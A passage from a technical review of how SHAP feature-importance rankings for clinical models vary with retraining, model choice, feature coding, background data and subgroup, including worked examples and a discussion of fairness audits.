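The likely reason is that a flexible model can fit 313 training patients about equally well with many different functions, and the seed influences which one training finds. With 36,000 people, fewer functions fit the data equally well. The background sample had 100 records in every dataset, so the noise it adds doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. But the four datasets also differ in subject and number of features, so the comparison can't prove that size is the cause.

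The seed matters much less for some models. A logistic regression with a fixed penalty normally has one best solution, so retraining it on the same patients gives practically the same ranking.

Importance rankings are more likely to change with retraining when a study trains separate models for women and men, because each model has only part of the data. If two models trained on the same women rank different features fifth, a similar difference between the women's model and the men's is not evidence of a sex difference. Intervals for the comparison need to include the variation from retraining.

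### Choosing another model of similar accuracy

Differences like those between the four myocardial infarction models, which ranked body mass index anywhere from third to last, have also appeared elsewhere. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on eICU, a US database of intensive-care stays. The models had AUCs between 0.816 and 0.871. Three of them ranked the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, first, but the interpretation of some other measurements differed between models.

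One patient's temperature of 40.6°C was the second-strongest factor in favour of survival in both the random forest and the logistic regression. In the naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent within each outcome group, it was the strongest factor pointing to death. The logistic regression has only one slope for temperature, so if low temperatures raise the predicted risk, high ones must lower it. For another patient, a low white blood cell count lowered the predicted risk in the logistic regression but raised it in a boosting model, although the two models had almost the same AUC (0.855 and 0.863).

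Part of the disagreement may come from how the SHAP values were calculated rather than from the models. Stenwig and colleagues used exact SHAP values for the tree models, a sampling estimate for naive Bayes, and a version that allows for correlated features for logistic regression. The naive Bayes model was also clearly less accurate than the others. But these differences can't explain why a model that fits a straight line handles fever differently from one that fits a curve.

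Two comparisons from 2026 found more agreement at the top of the ranking. In the kidney study by Schliephacke and colleagues, age ranked first and a measure of kidney function second in every model except the single decision tree, where age ranked second. The tree was also much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.84–0.87 for the others. Further down, the models differed. The boosting model's top ten included three measures of kidney function, while the neural network's included seven. Each model used its own selection of features, so some of this difference arose before training.

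Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared three models that distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease: a decision tree (92% accuracy), a boosting model (93%) and a neural network (91%). All three ranked a clinical dementia rating first, which is unsurprising because the rating measures cognitive impairment directly. The features ranked next differed between models. The neural network's ranking may differ partly because it could not handle missing values and so used only 737 of the 2,422 patients.

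Models with similar accuracy can also give similar explanations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), 27 models of wine quality from two model families almost always agreed on the most important feature. Such agreement is likely when a single predictor dominates. The choice of model matters more for the lower ranks, where features can often partly replace one another.

Even the settings of a single type of model can change a ranking. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of the penalty that keeps coefficients small. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but the gene *HMGCS2* was among the top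 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones.

Averaging explanations over many settings is a common remedy, but it did not settle which genes mattered. The averaged top-50 list shared 41 genes with the list from the closest single model, but which model was closest depended on the range of penalties the analyst had tried. *HMGCS2* appeared in none of the 50 averaged lists that Bensmail simulated with a conventional range.

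### Training on other patients

Bensmail also reconstructed a published method for finding biomarkers and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the original patients. The averaged explanation gave a list of 50 genes. At most 23 of them were in any one model's top 50, and none was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

Bensmail also explained the same patients with every model, and the rankings still disagreed. The variation therefore came from the models, not just from differences between the patients explained, and a test-set bootstrap can't detect it. Gene data are an extreme case, with thousands of features, many of them correlated. A model with 20 clinical measurements should be more stable, but its ranking can be checked the same way, by resampling the training patients, refitting the model each time, and explaining one fixed set of patients.

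### Recoding a feature

A ranking can also change when the patients stay the same and only the coding of a feature differs. In the logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.05 per year of age and an average age of 60, a 66-year-old has an attribution of 0.30 for age and a 71-year-old has 0.55. Suppose the hospital now groups ages into 20-year bands and replaces each age with the middle of its band, while the coefficient and the average stay the same. The 66-year-old now counts as 60 and the 71-year-old as 80, so their attributions become zero and 1.0.

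Splitting a category into several columns can lower its rank. Suppose a third of patients have elective admissions, a third urgent and a third emergency, and an additive model assigns them −0.6, 0 and +0.6 on the log-odds scale. As a single feature, admission type has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40. If the software uses a separate yes/no column for each type, the elective and emergency columns get 0.27 each and the urgent column gets zero. A blood test with a value of 0.30 would then move from second place to first. Adding each patient's signed attributions across the three columns before averaging the absolute values, as with correlated features, restores the 0.40.

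Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how recoding a feature affects its importance rank, using a boosting model that predicts income from US census data. They grouped age into five or ten bands and retrained the model each time. The rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people, and it often dropped by three to five places for people whose top feature had been age. The data had only eight features, but a shift of 20 places was possible because categorical features were split into one column per category and each column was ranked separately.

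They also showed that changing how a feature is coded can alter an explanation without retraining the model. For one person, grouping age into 12 bands moved it from first to fifth place in importance. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. An organisation could merge categories in this way to hide a model's reliance on race.

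*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) later reported much smaller changes in rank. Patel trained a random forest on another census dataset, kept it fixed, and grouped age into three, five or ten bands for 120 people. Grouping typically changed the attribution for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning Kernel SHAP with a new seed did. But the top three features typically stayed the same, and the median rank correlation between the orderings before and after grouping was at least 0.979.

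Patel kept each category as a single feature, leaving only 12 to rank, which may be one reason the ranks moved less. Patel also proves that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages before they enter a fixed model is the same as explaining a person with a rounded age against a background of rounded ages. Grouping changes the model's inputs, so its predictions can change too. With three age bands of equal width, the predicted class changed for 5.8% of people.

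## Why can rankings differ between subgroups when each feature has the same effect?

A feature's rank depends partly on which patients' predictions are being explained. With the same model and coding, a feature can rank first among women and second among men, or first among younger patients and second among older ones, even though the model treats it identically in both groups. Recoding a feature can also change its rank, even when the patients stay the same.

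### How a feature's spread enters its score

A logistic regression without interaction terms shows this most clearly. Because it is additive on the log-odds scale, a feature's marginal attribution is its own term in the sum minus the average of that term over the background. For feature *i*, with coefficient *β<sub>i</sub>* and background mean *μ<sub>i</sub>*, this gives

$$\phi_i=\beta_i x_i-\beta_i\mu_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

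In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues point out that the formula holds even when the features are correlated.

Averaging the absolute values over a group of patients *T* gives the score that importance plots show:

$$I_i=|\beta_i|\times\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}|x_i-\mu_i|$$

The coefficient describes how the model uses the feature, while the average on the right measures how far these patients typically are from the background mean, which does not depend on the model. If each group serves as its own background, this average measures the feature's spread within the group. For a normally distributed feature, it then equals the standard deviation (SD) times √(2/π), or about 0.798 SD.

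If a share *p* of the group has a yes/no feature, the feature's mean is *p*. Patients with the feature are 1 − *p* above the mean and the others are *p* below it, so the average distance from the mean is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when half the group has the feature and zero when everyone or no one does. A diagnosis that 90% of the group has therefore gets the same score as one that 10% has, if their coefficients are equal.

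### Two groups with the same coefficients

Suppose a model predicts the risk of stroke from systolic blood pressure and diabetes. In both patient groups, each extra mm Hg adds 0.03 to the log-odds and diabetes adds 0.8. The groups differ only in the distribution of these features among their patients. Blood pressure is normally distributed within each group, and each group's SHAP values are computed using that group as the background data.

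| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (mm Hg) | 130 | 160 |
| SD of pressure (mm Hg) | 20 | 10 |
| Patients with diabetes | 10% | 40% |
| Average distance from the mean pressure (0.798 × SD) | 15.96 | 7.98 |
| **Score for pressure (0.03 × distance)** | **0.479** | **0.239** |
| Average distance for diabetes (2*p*(1 − *p*)) | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| **Score for diabetes (0.8 × distance)** | **0.144** | **0.384** |

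Blood pressure ranks first in group A and diabetes ranks first in group B, even though each feature has the same effect in both groups. A rise of 10 mm Hg multiplies the predicted odds of stroke by 1.35, and diabetes multiplies them by 2.23. From the two bar plots alone, a reader might instead conclude that blood pressure matters half as much in group B, or that diabetes has become the main driver of stroke there.

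Converting the scores to percentages doesn't help. The two scores add up to 0.623 in each group, so pressure's share is 77% in group A and 38% in group B.

Scores can also be equal when the coefficients differ. If each mm Hg added only 0.015 in group A, pressure would score 0.239 there, the same as in group B, because the larger spread in group A would offset the smaller coefficient.

### A shared background

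A pooled background gives both groups the same reference point. If it contains equal numbers from each group, its mean pressure is 145 mm Hg and 25% of its patients have diabetes.

A patient with diabetes now has a SHAP value of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for that feature, and a patient without it has 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.20. In group A, 10% of patients have diabetes, so the average absolute SHAP value is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.240. In group B, 40% have it, so the average is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.360.

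For pressure, each group's mean is now 15 mm Hg away from the background mean. If *d* is this gap, *σ* the group's SD and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the average distance from the background mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}+d\,\bigl(2\Phi(d/\sigma)-1\bigr)$$

This comes to 20.25 mm Hg in group A and 15.59 in group B. Multiplying by 0.03 gives scores of 0.607 and 0.468. The last row of the next table repeats the calculation for a pooled background in which 90% of the patients come from group A.

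| Background | Pressure, A | Diabetes, A | Pressure, B | Diabetes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own patients | 0.479 | 0.144 | 0.239 | 0.384 |
| Pooled, half from each group | 0.607 | 0.240 | 0.468 | 0.360 |
| Pooled, 90% from group A | 0.484 | 0.163 | 0.811 | 0.341 |

With the equal pooled background, pressure ranks first in both groups, so the reversal disappears. But pooling hasn't isolated the effect of pressure, which still scores 30% higher in group A than in group B even though its coefficient is the same in both.

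The score for pressure in group B now also mostly reflects the group's higher average pressure relative to the pooled average, rather than differences in risk between patients within the group. The average signed attribution for pressure in group B is 0.03 × 15 = 0.45, which is nearly all of the score of 0.468.

The last row shows that a pooled score also depends on whom the study recruited. The score for pressure in group B rises from 0.468 to 0.811 only because group B makes up less of the background, which moves the background mean further from group B's values. A small subgroup can therefore get high scores for the features on which its values differ from the majority's.

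Because this model is additive, a dependence plot would show that the coefficients are equal. The line for pressure has a slope of 0.03 in both groups, whichever background the analyst uses.

Conditional attributions also depend on the correlation between features, which may differ between groups. Other importance measures can depend on it too. *Feature Importance* (2023) examines LOCO, which measures how much predictive information a linear model loses without a given feature. The LOCO score is the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Suppose pressure has an SD of 20 and a coefficient of 0.03, and the model has one other feature. If the correlation between the two features is 0.8, the LOCO score for pressure is 0.13. In a group with the same coefficient and SD but a correlation of 0.4, the score is 0.30.

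### Baseline risk

All the scores so far are in log-odds. Many clinical papers report SHAP values as probabilities, which brings in the group's baseline risk.

Diabetes adds 0.8 to each patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.23. For a patient with a 2% risk, the odds rise from 0.020 to 0.045 and the risk rises to 4.3%, an increase of 2.3 percentage points. For a patient with a 30% risk, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.95 and the risk rises to 48.8%, an increase of about 19 points. In absolute terms, diabetes adds about eight times as much predicted risk for the second patient. A hospital planning its services may care about that difference, but the model's coefficient for diabetes is the same for both patients.

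The ranking can change between subgroups because baseline risk doesn't always enlarge every feature's score by the same factor. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the patients have diabetes, with a coefficient of 0.8, and 10% independently have heart failure, with a coefficient of 2. Each group's SHAP values use that group as the background. A patient with neither condition has a predicted risk of 2% in the low-risk group and 30% in the high-risk group.

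| Mean absolute SHAP | Diabetes | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, either group | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Probability, low-risk group | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Probability, high-risk group | 9.0 points | 7.6 points |

Diabetes ranks first in both groups on the log-odds scale, but heart failure ranks first in the low-risk group on the probability scale. In that group, heart failure alone raises the risk from 2% to 13%, nearly five times the increase from diabetes. In the high-risk group it raises the risk from 30% to 76%, only about two and a half times the increase from diabetes, because a probability can't go above 100%. Heart failure is also much rarer than diabetes, and only the ratio in the low-risk group is large enough to offset that.

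*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives the attribution formulas for a model with two independent, normally distributed features. On the probability scale, a feature's attribution also depends on the patient's value for the other feature and on both features' variances.

Even the sign of an attribution can differ between the log-odds and probability scales. For example, if a patient is exactly average on both features and the population's average log-odds is above zero, both attributions are zero on the log-odds scale but positive on the probability scale. Kumar and Chandran also find patients for whom the most important feature depends on the scale. A comparison between subgroups is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state its units, and impossible to interpret if the two subgroups' plots use different units.

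### Separately trained models

In the examples so far, the analyst knows the coefficients. A study that trains one model for each group has to estimate them, and the smaller group's estimates are less reliable. Reliability usually depends mainly on the number of events, such as deaths or strokes, rather than the number of patients.

For a yes/no feature in a simple logistic regression, the standard error of the coefficient is roughly

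$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,r(1-r)\,p(1-p)}}$$

where *n* is the number of patients, *r* the share who have the event and *p* the share who have the feature. Suppose a study includes 4,000 men with 400 events and 1,000 women with 50 events, and 20% of each sex have diabetes. The standard error is then about 0.13 for men and 0.36 for women.

If the true coefficient is 0.8 in both sexes, about 95% of such studies would estimate it between 0.54 and 1.06 for men, and between 0.09 and 1.51 for women. Multiplying these ranges by 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.32 gives SHAP scores of 0.17 to 0.34 for men and 0.03 to 0.48 for women. Diabetes could easily rank near the top in one sex and near the bottom in the other.

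Taking absolute values also inflates the scores of features that have no effect. For a yes/no feature with a true coefficient of zero and the same 20% prevalence, chance alone would give an average score of about 0.03 in the men's model and 0.09 in the women's, making the feature look almost three times as important in women. If both models use the same fixed penalty to keep coefficients small, it normally shrinks them more in the group with fewer events, so the women's scores might instead be too low.

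If two features are equally important in both groups and the models are trained on different patients, the features will rank in opposite orders about half the time by chance. With five equally important features, the top feature will differ between the two groups about 80% of the time.

Correlated features make such flips more common. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined how often pairs of features change order between separately trained models. The order was unstable for 41% of pairs when features were ranked by mean absolute SHAP, and for 91% when they were ranked by permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled. The paper attributes SHAP's lower rate to its averaging over many subsets of features. It also shows that the efficiency axiom does not prevent these flips, because the total it fixes differs between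 models.

### An older dispute about coefficients

Statisticians argued about this kind of comparison long before SHAP existed, in the context of standardised regression coefficients. A standardised coefficient is the change in the outcome when a feature rises by one SD rather than one unit. Researchers use it to compare features with different units, such as age and blood pressure. If the feature is standardised but the outcome is not, the coefficient for blood pressure in the stroke example is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 in group A and 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 in group B. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, mean absolute SHAP with the group's own background is 0.798 times the absolute value of this coefficient.

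*Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* advised against using standardised coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) raised the same objection in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect*. More recently, *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* repeated the warning that standardised coefficients don't automatically allow comparisons between subsamples. These warnings also apply to mean absolute SHAP in a linear model, because it is nearly the same number as the standardised coefficient.

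Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that in logistic regression it can be misleading to compare even the unstandardised coefficients, which are equal in the stroke example. His example is promotion to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In separate models for each sex, each additional article published raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference.

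To see what else could produce this gap, Allison treats promotion as the result of an unobserved propensity that has to pass a threshold. The propensity depends on the measured features, each with its own effect *α*, and on everything the study didn't measure. The standard deviation of this unexplained part is proportional to *σ*. Because nobody observes the propensity itself, logistic regression has no scale for it, and estimates

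$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}$$

If unmeasured factors vary more among women, every coefficient in the women's model shrinks, even if the underlying effects are the same for both sexes. Allison considered this greater variation plausible because women's careers were more varied at the time. A model with equal underlying effects but different amounts of unexplained variation fitted the data about as well as one with separate coefficients for each sex (*p* = 0.13). With so few women, this doesn't prove that the effects were equal, but a difference in unexplained variation could also explain the gap.

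*Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010) showed how large the shrinkage can be, using 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 people and two uncorrelated features with an SD of 1. The first feature's true coefficient was 1. Leaving the second feature out of the model reduced the estimate for the first to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61 when the second feature's coefficient was 0.5, 1 or 2, respectively.

The missing feature doesn't have to be a confounder. Suppose a hospital's records omit a factor that strongly affects stroke risk in one group and hardly matters in the other. That omission could make the coefficient for blood pressure 40% smaller in the first group, even though blood pressure works the same way in both. Its SHAP score on the log-odds scale would shrink by the same proportion.

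Mood suggests comparing effects on the probability of the outcome, averaged over everyone in the group. In one simulated dataset, adding the missing feature raised the coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but left the average effect on the probability at about 14 percentage points per unit. Long and Mustillo (2018) also compare groups in terms of probabilities. But effects on the probability depend on baseline risk. When Mood lowered the share of people with the outcome from 50% to 14%, a coefficient of about 1.0 corresponded to an average effect of only 8 percentage points.

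Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that most researchers have little reason to worry about Allison's problem. They accept the mathematics, but point out that the problem arises only if the unobserved propensity is the subject of the study. Researchers who study death, for example, are usually interested in whether people die, not in an underlying tendency to die. If the propensity does matter, Kuha and Mills recommend measuring it better. They consider Allison's statistical correction a poor substitute because it requires assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

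On unmeasured causes, Kuha and Mills argue that an effect always belongs to a particular group. In their example of two groups of 600 people, 210 people in each group would have a successful outcome without treatment. With treatment, the number rises to 300 in group A and 330 in group B, so the treatment works for 90 people in A and 120 in B. The odds ratios are 1.86 and 2.27. They differ because the groups contain different mixtures of people, and Kuha and Mills consider this a correct finding, not a bias.

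This seems right for a well-estimated coefficient. Allison's position is closer to it than the titles suggest, since he accepts that comparing population averages "may be acceptable" for purely descriptive purposes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a researcher wants the average effect in a group or something closer to the effect on an individual.

However, the reply doesn't make mean absolute SHAP a measure of effect. The groups in the treatment example respond differently to the same change, but those in the stroke example respond identically and still get different scores. Kuha and Mills themselves object to causal readings of coefficients standardised by the outcome's total variation, because those coefficients also depend on how the feature is distributed in each group.

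### A warning from a clinical primer

In their 2026 guide for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP "to compare individual patients across subgroups" because, they say, attributions "are not calibrated across different patient populations". They give no derivation or reference for this claim. The word "calibrated" is also confusing, because it normally means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, and an attribution has no observed frequency to match.

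If the warning means that an attribution of zero may mean something different in each group, the stroke model supports it. When each group is its own background, a patient with a pressure of 150 mm Hg has an attribution of 0.03 × (150 − 130) = +0.6 in group A and 0.03 × (150 − 160) = −0.3 in group B. The same pressure appears to raise one patient's risk and lower the other's. With the equal pooled background, both patients have an attribution of +0.15.

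The advice is too broad as a general ban, because two patients' attributions can be compared as descriptions of how the model reached its predictions if they share a model, a background and a scale, whichever subgroups the patients belong to. It is also too narrow. Clinical papers more often compare average scores or rankings than individual patients, and these still depend on a feature's spread even when the background is shared. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with a low average impact can be critical in a subgroup, but they also call standardised coefficients a "straightforward" measure of importance without mentioning that these depend on spread in the same way.

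### Comparisons that describe the predictions

A difference in scores between groups can still be useful. With each group as its own background, the scores show which features account for the differences in predicted risk among its patients. Nearly everyone in group B has high blood pressure, so a patient's exact pressure does little to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, and diabetes status separates them better. If a clinic had time to fill in only one missing value per patient before using the model, the better choice would usually be diabetes status in group B and blood pressure in group A.

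The same scores are a poor guide to which changes would lower the predictions. Reducing a patient's blood pressure by 20 mm Hg in the model lowers the log-odds by 0.6 in either group, even though blood pressure ranks second in group B.

With a pooled background, signed averages are often more informative than absolute ones. Here, blood pressure moves group B's average prediction 0.45 above the pooled average on the log-odds scale and group A's 0.45 below it, while diabetes contributes 0.12 in each direction. Group B's higher blood pressure therefore accounts for most of the difference in average predicted log-odds between the groups. This is a meaningful description of the two populations, even though blood pressure has the same effect on the model's predictions in both.

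## Can SHAP show that a model treats groups differently?

In the stroke example, group B has a higher average predicted risk because its patients have higher blood pressure. The model isn't given each patient's group. Saying that a model "treats groups differently" can mean that its average predictions differ between groups, as they do here, or that it uses group membership itself. Both are claims about the model's behaviour, not about physiology.

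A model uses a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, directly if changing that one input changes the prediction. It can also use a stand-in. For example, a model without sex as an input can still separate most men from most women if it includes height and haemoglobin. Average predictions can differ between groups for either of these reasons, or because the groups have different risk factors. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) uses the corresponding legal terms, disparate treatment for explicit use of group membership and disparate impact for harm to a group from a seemingly neutral rule. The paper's clinical example of direct use is UTICalc, a tool that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in young children with fever. UTICalc originally included race as a predictor, and later analysis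 found that this perpetuated disparities in treatment.

### A model that uses only sex

*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023) describes a model that recommends surgery for every man and no woman. The data also record whether each patient is eligible for surgery, meaning likely to benefit from it. The model does not use eligibility, but men are more often eligible. The example adapts a hiring model by Merrick and Taly. With the numbers from that model, 50% of patients are eligible men, 40% are ineligible men and 10% are ineligible women.

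The baseline is 0.9, the share of men. For an eligible man, knowing his sex raises the expected output to 1. Knowing only his eligibility leaves the expected output at 0.9 under marginal SHAP, which fills in sex from all patients. Conditional SHAP raises it to 1, because every eligible patient in these data is a man. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the first row of the table, and the same steps give the other rows.

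| Patient | Output | Marginal, sex | Marginal, eligibility | Conditional, sex | Conditional, eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible man | 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ineligible man | 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Ineligible woman | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.05 |

A reviewer who saw only the eligible man's conditional attributions would think the model weighted his sex and his clinical need equally. Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that conditional SHAP makes such a model look fairer than it is. The problem is smaller across the whole cohort, where the mean absolute conditional values are 0.17 for sex and 0.05 for eligibility.

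Marginal SHAP correctly gives eligibility nothing, but its value of 0.10 for a man's sex looks minor for the only feature that matters, because 90% of the background patients are men. (Ter-Minassian and colleagues print a value of 1 for sex, but the attribution is 1 minus the share of men.)

Conditional SHAP can also give sex a non-zero attribution when the model doesn't use it, as it did for body mass index in the survey data on mortality. If the model recommended surgery for all eligible patients and nobody else, conditional SHAP would still assign 0.03 to an eligible man's sex. A non-zero conditional attribution for sex is therefore not evidence that the model uses sex directly.

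### Zero attribution despite direct use

Marginal SHAP can also miss a model's direct use of a group attribute such as sex. Suppose a model recommends surgery only for eligible men, so it would not recommend it for an eligible woman. If a hospital computes SHAP values using a background dataset of only men, sex gets a value of exactly zero for an eligible man because every background patient is also male. Heart failure got a value of zero on the heart-failure ward for the same reason.

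A veterans' hospital with almost no female patients could run into this problem without intending to hide anything. A SHAP value of zero for sex means little unless the background data include both sexes.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues conclude that a marginal attribution of zero is necessary for counterfactual fairness, but not sufficient. Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same if their sex had been different. The conclusion holds if every other input stays fixed when sex changes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the usual definition, in which everything that depends on sex changes too. Under that definition, a zero isn't necessary. If being male adds 13 cm to height, a model that subtracts 13 cm from men's heights uses sex directly, but this cancels the effect of sex on the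 prediction.

### Zero attribution and unequal predictions

Even when the background data includes both groups, a protected feature can have zero attribution for every patient while predictions depend on group membership. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, construct a case where this happens with both versions of SHAP. In a clinical version, a model's risk score is the result of one standardised blood test. Patients in group A have results of −1 or +1, and patients in group B have results of −2 or +2, with all four results equally common.

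Marginal SHAP gives group membership zero attribution because the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP also gives it zero because the average result is 0 in both groups, so learning a patient's group doesn't change the expected score. But if the hospital sets an alarm at 1.5, it will go off for half of group B and nobody in group A. Mougan and colleagues prove that zero attribution does guarantee that predictions are independent of the group for a linear model with independent features. Clinical features are rarely independent, so this guarantee has little practical use.

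Similar results occur in real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a neural network trained on US census data to predict income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other group's rate. The paper suggests that the network used features correlated with race. This is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, as the stroke example shows.

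*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) tries to separate the direct and indirect ways race is related to mortgage denials in US lending data. Its causal analysis estimates a direct effect of 1.9 percentage points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through features such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race. SHAP assigns the indirect effect to those other features, which also contain information about the applicant's ability to repay.

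The difference between 0.8 and 1.9 is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. In an additive model, a yes/no feature that adds 1.9 points to the prediction has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most 0.95, because SHAP measures distance from the average. If 0.8 is a mean absolute SHAP value, both numbers could describe the same direct effect.

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the attributions for all the features instead of only the protected one. They train a second model to predict a person's group from their attributions. If the second model can't do better than an AUC of 0.5, they say the first model achieves "equal treatment". Since attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant, identical distributions of attributions in two groups imply identical distributions of predictions. The reverse doesn't hold, because differences in the attributions for two features can cancel.

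However, a model can fail this test even if it applies one formula to everyone. The stroke model would fail because blood pressure and diabetes are distributed differently in the two groups. A failed test shows that the mix of attributions differs between groups, but finding out whether the model or the patients' characteristics caused the difference takes further work.

### Searching many subgroups

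The comparisons so far involve two groups chosen in advance. A model might behave unusually only for a combination, such as older women from one ethnic minority. With ten yes/no characteristics, each of which a definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are already 59,049 possible definitions. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a way to search such a space without checking every subgroup. For SHAP, their measure of disparity for feature *j* and subgroup *g* is

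$$D_j(g)=\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x\in g}\phi_j(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\right|$$

where *n* is the number of people in the dataset. The formula compares averages of signed attributions, unlike the usual bar plot.

The algorithm gives each protected characteristic a weight, adds up the weights for each person, and puts everyone above a threshold in the subgroup. It then alternates between choosing weights that increase the disparity and adjusting a penalty that keeps the subgroup within a set size range, such as 1–5% of the dataset. The search usually finished within 3,000 rounds.

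Chang and colleagues tested it on four datasets, none of them clinical. They used SHAP, LIME (which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near that case), and two other measures of importance. The table shows the largest disparities they found with SHAP, measured using data from people who weren't included in the search. COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

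| Dataset (people) | Prediction | Feature | Average attribution, everyone | Average attribution, subgroup | Subgroup's share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (395) | Mathematics grade | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| COMPAS (6,172) | Reoffending within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| COMPAS (6,172) | COMPAS risk score | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% |
| Bank (30,488) | Opening an account | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% |
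| Folktables (50,008) | Income above $50,000 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

Chang and colleagues also report ratios, including a subgroup for which age was 225 times as important as for everyone, according to LIME. Such ratios mean little for signed averages. If the background is the whole dataset, every feature's signed SHAP values average exactly zero over that dataset, so almost any subgroup will look many times more important. The differences are more informative, but in an additive model they equal the feature's effect multiplied by the gap between the subgroup's average value and everyone's. A subgroup of young people will therefore show a disparity for age in any such model that uses age. In COMPAS, the search could use age to define subgroups, and one subgroup it found for age with LIME consisted mainly of young, non-Asian people.

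The subgroups often differed on standard measures of fairness too. In the COMPAS subgroup with an average attribution of 0.41 for age, the rate of positive predictions was 37 percentage points higher than for the whole dataset, and the false-positive rate was 40 points higher. This agreement is partly arithmetic, because a subgroup's average attributions add up to its average prediction minus the baseline. A large disparity in one feature therefore shifts the predictions unless other features offset it. However, the same subgroup had a lower calibration error than the whole dataset. Chang and colleagues present the search as an aid to investigation rather than proof of bias.

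They also checked how easily the search produces false alarms. In simulated data on 4,000 people, where the outcome was unrelated to protected characteristics, the largest disparity was 0.13. They then made one feature's effect 50 times as large for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the sample. The largest disparity rose to 27, and the subgroup with that disparity included 64% of the affected people. The search can therefore detect a strong simulated difference, but it identifies the affected group only approximately.

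In the real data, SHAP disparities were similar in the people used for the search and those held back. The choice of model mattered more. Replacing the random forest with a logistic regression for COMPAS reduced the disparity for age from 0.40 to 0.21, although it was still the largest. Searching combinations of characteristics wasn't always worthwhile, because in about half of the cases a subgroup defined by a single characteristic had a similar disparity.

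### Whether explanations are equally accurate for every group

A model could treat two groups alike and still have worse explanations for one of them. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* by measuring fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. They explained a logistic regression and a neural network with four methods. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, while a generalised additive model and a small decision tree imitate the whole model.

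The four datasets covered income, law students' bar exams, reoffending, and deaths in 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC. The protected characteristic was sex for the income and intensive-care data and race for the others. The models did not receive this characteristic as an input unless the researchers specified otherwise.

In the income data, the accuracy with which LIME's explanations reproduced the neural network's predictions differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and men. In the bar-exam data, the racial group with the lowest accuracy was 21.4 points below the average. In the intensive-care data, the accuracy gap between the sexes was only 1.4 points, but when the small decision tree imitated the logistic regression, its AUC for reproducing predictions differed by 8.1 points between the sexes.

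SHAP had no fidelity gap between women and men when it used every feature, because its attributions always add up exactly to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the features in the explanation, as many clinical plots do. The main gaps therefore come from LIME and the imitation models and shouldn't be quoted as results for complete SHAP explanations. SHAP's perfect score also doesn't show that its attributions are equally meaningful in both groups, since fidelity measures only whether they add up to the prediction.

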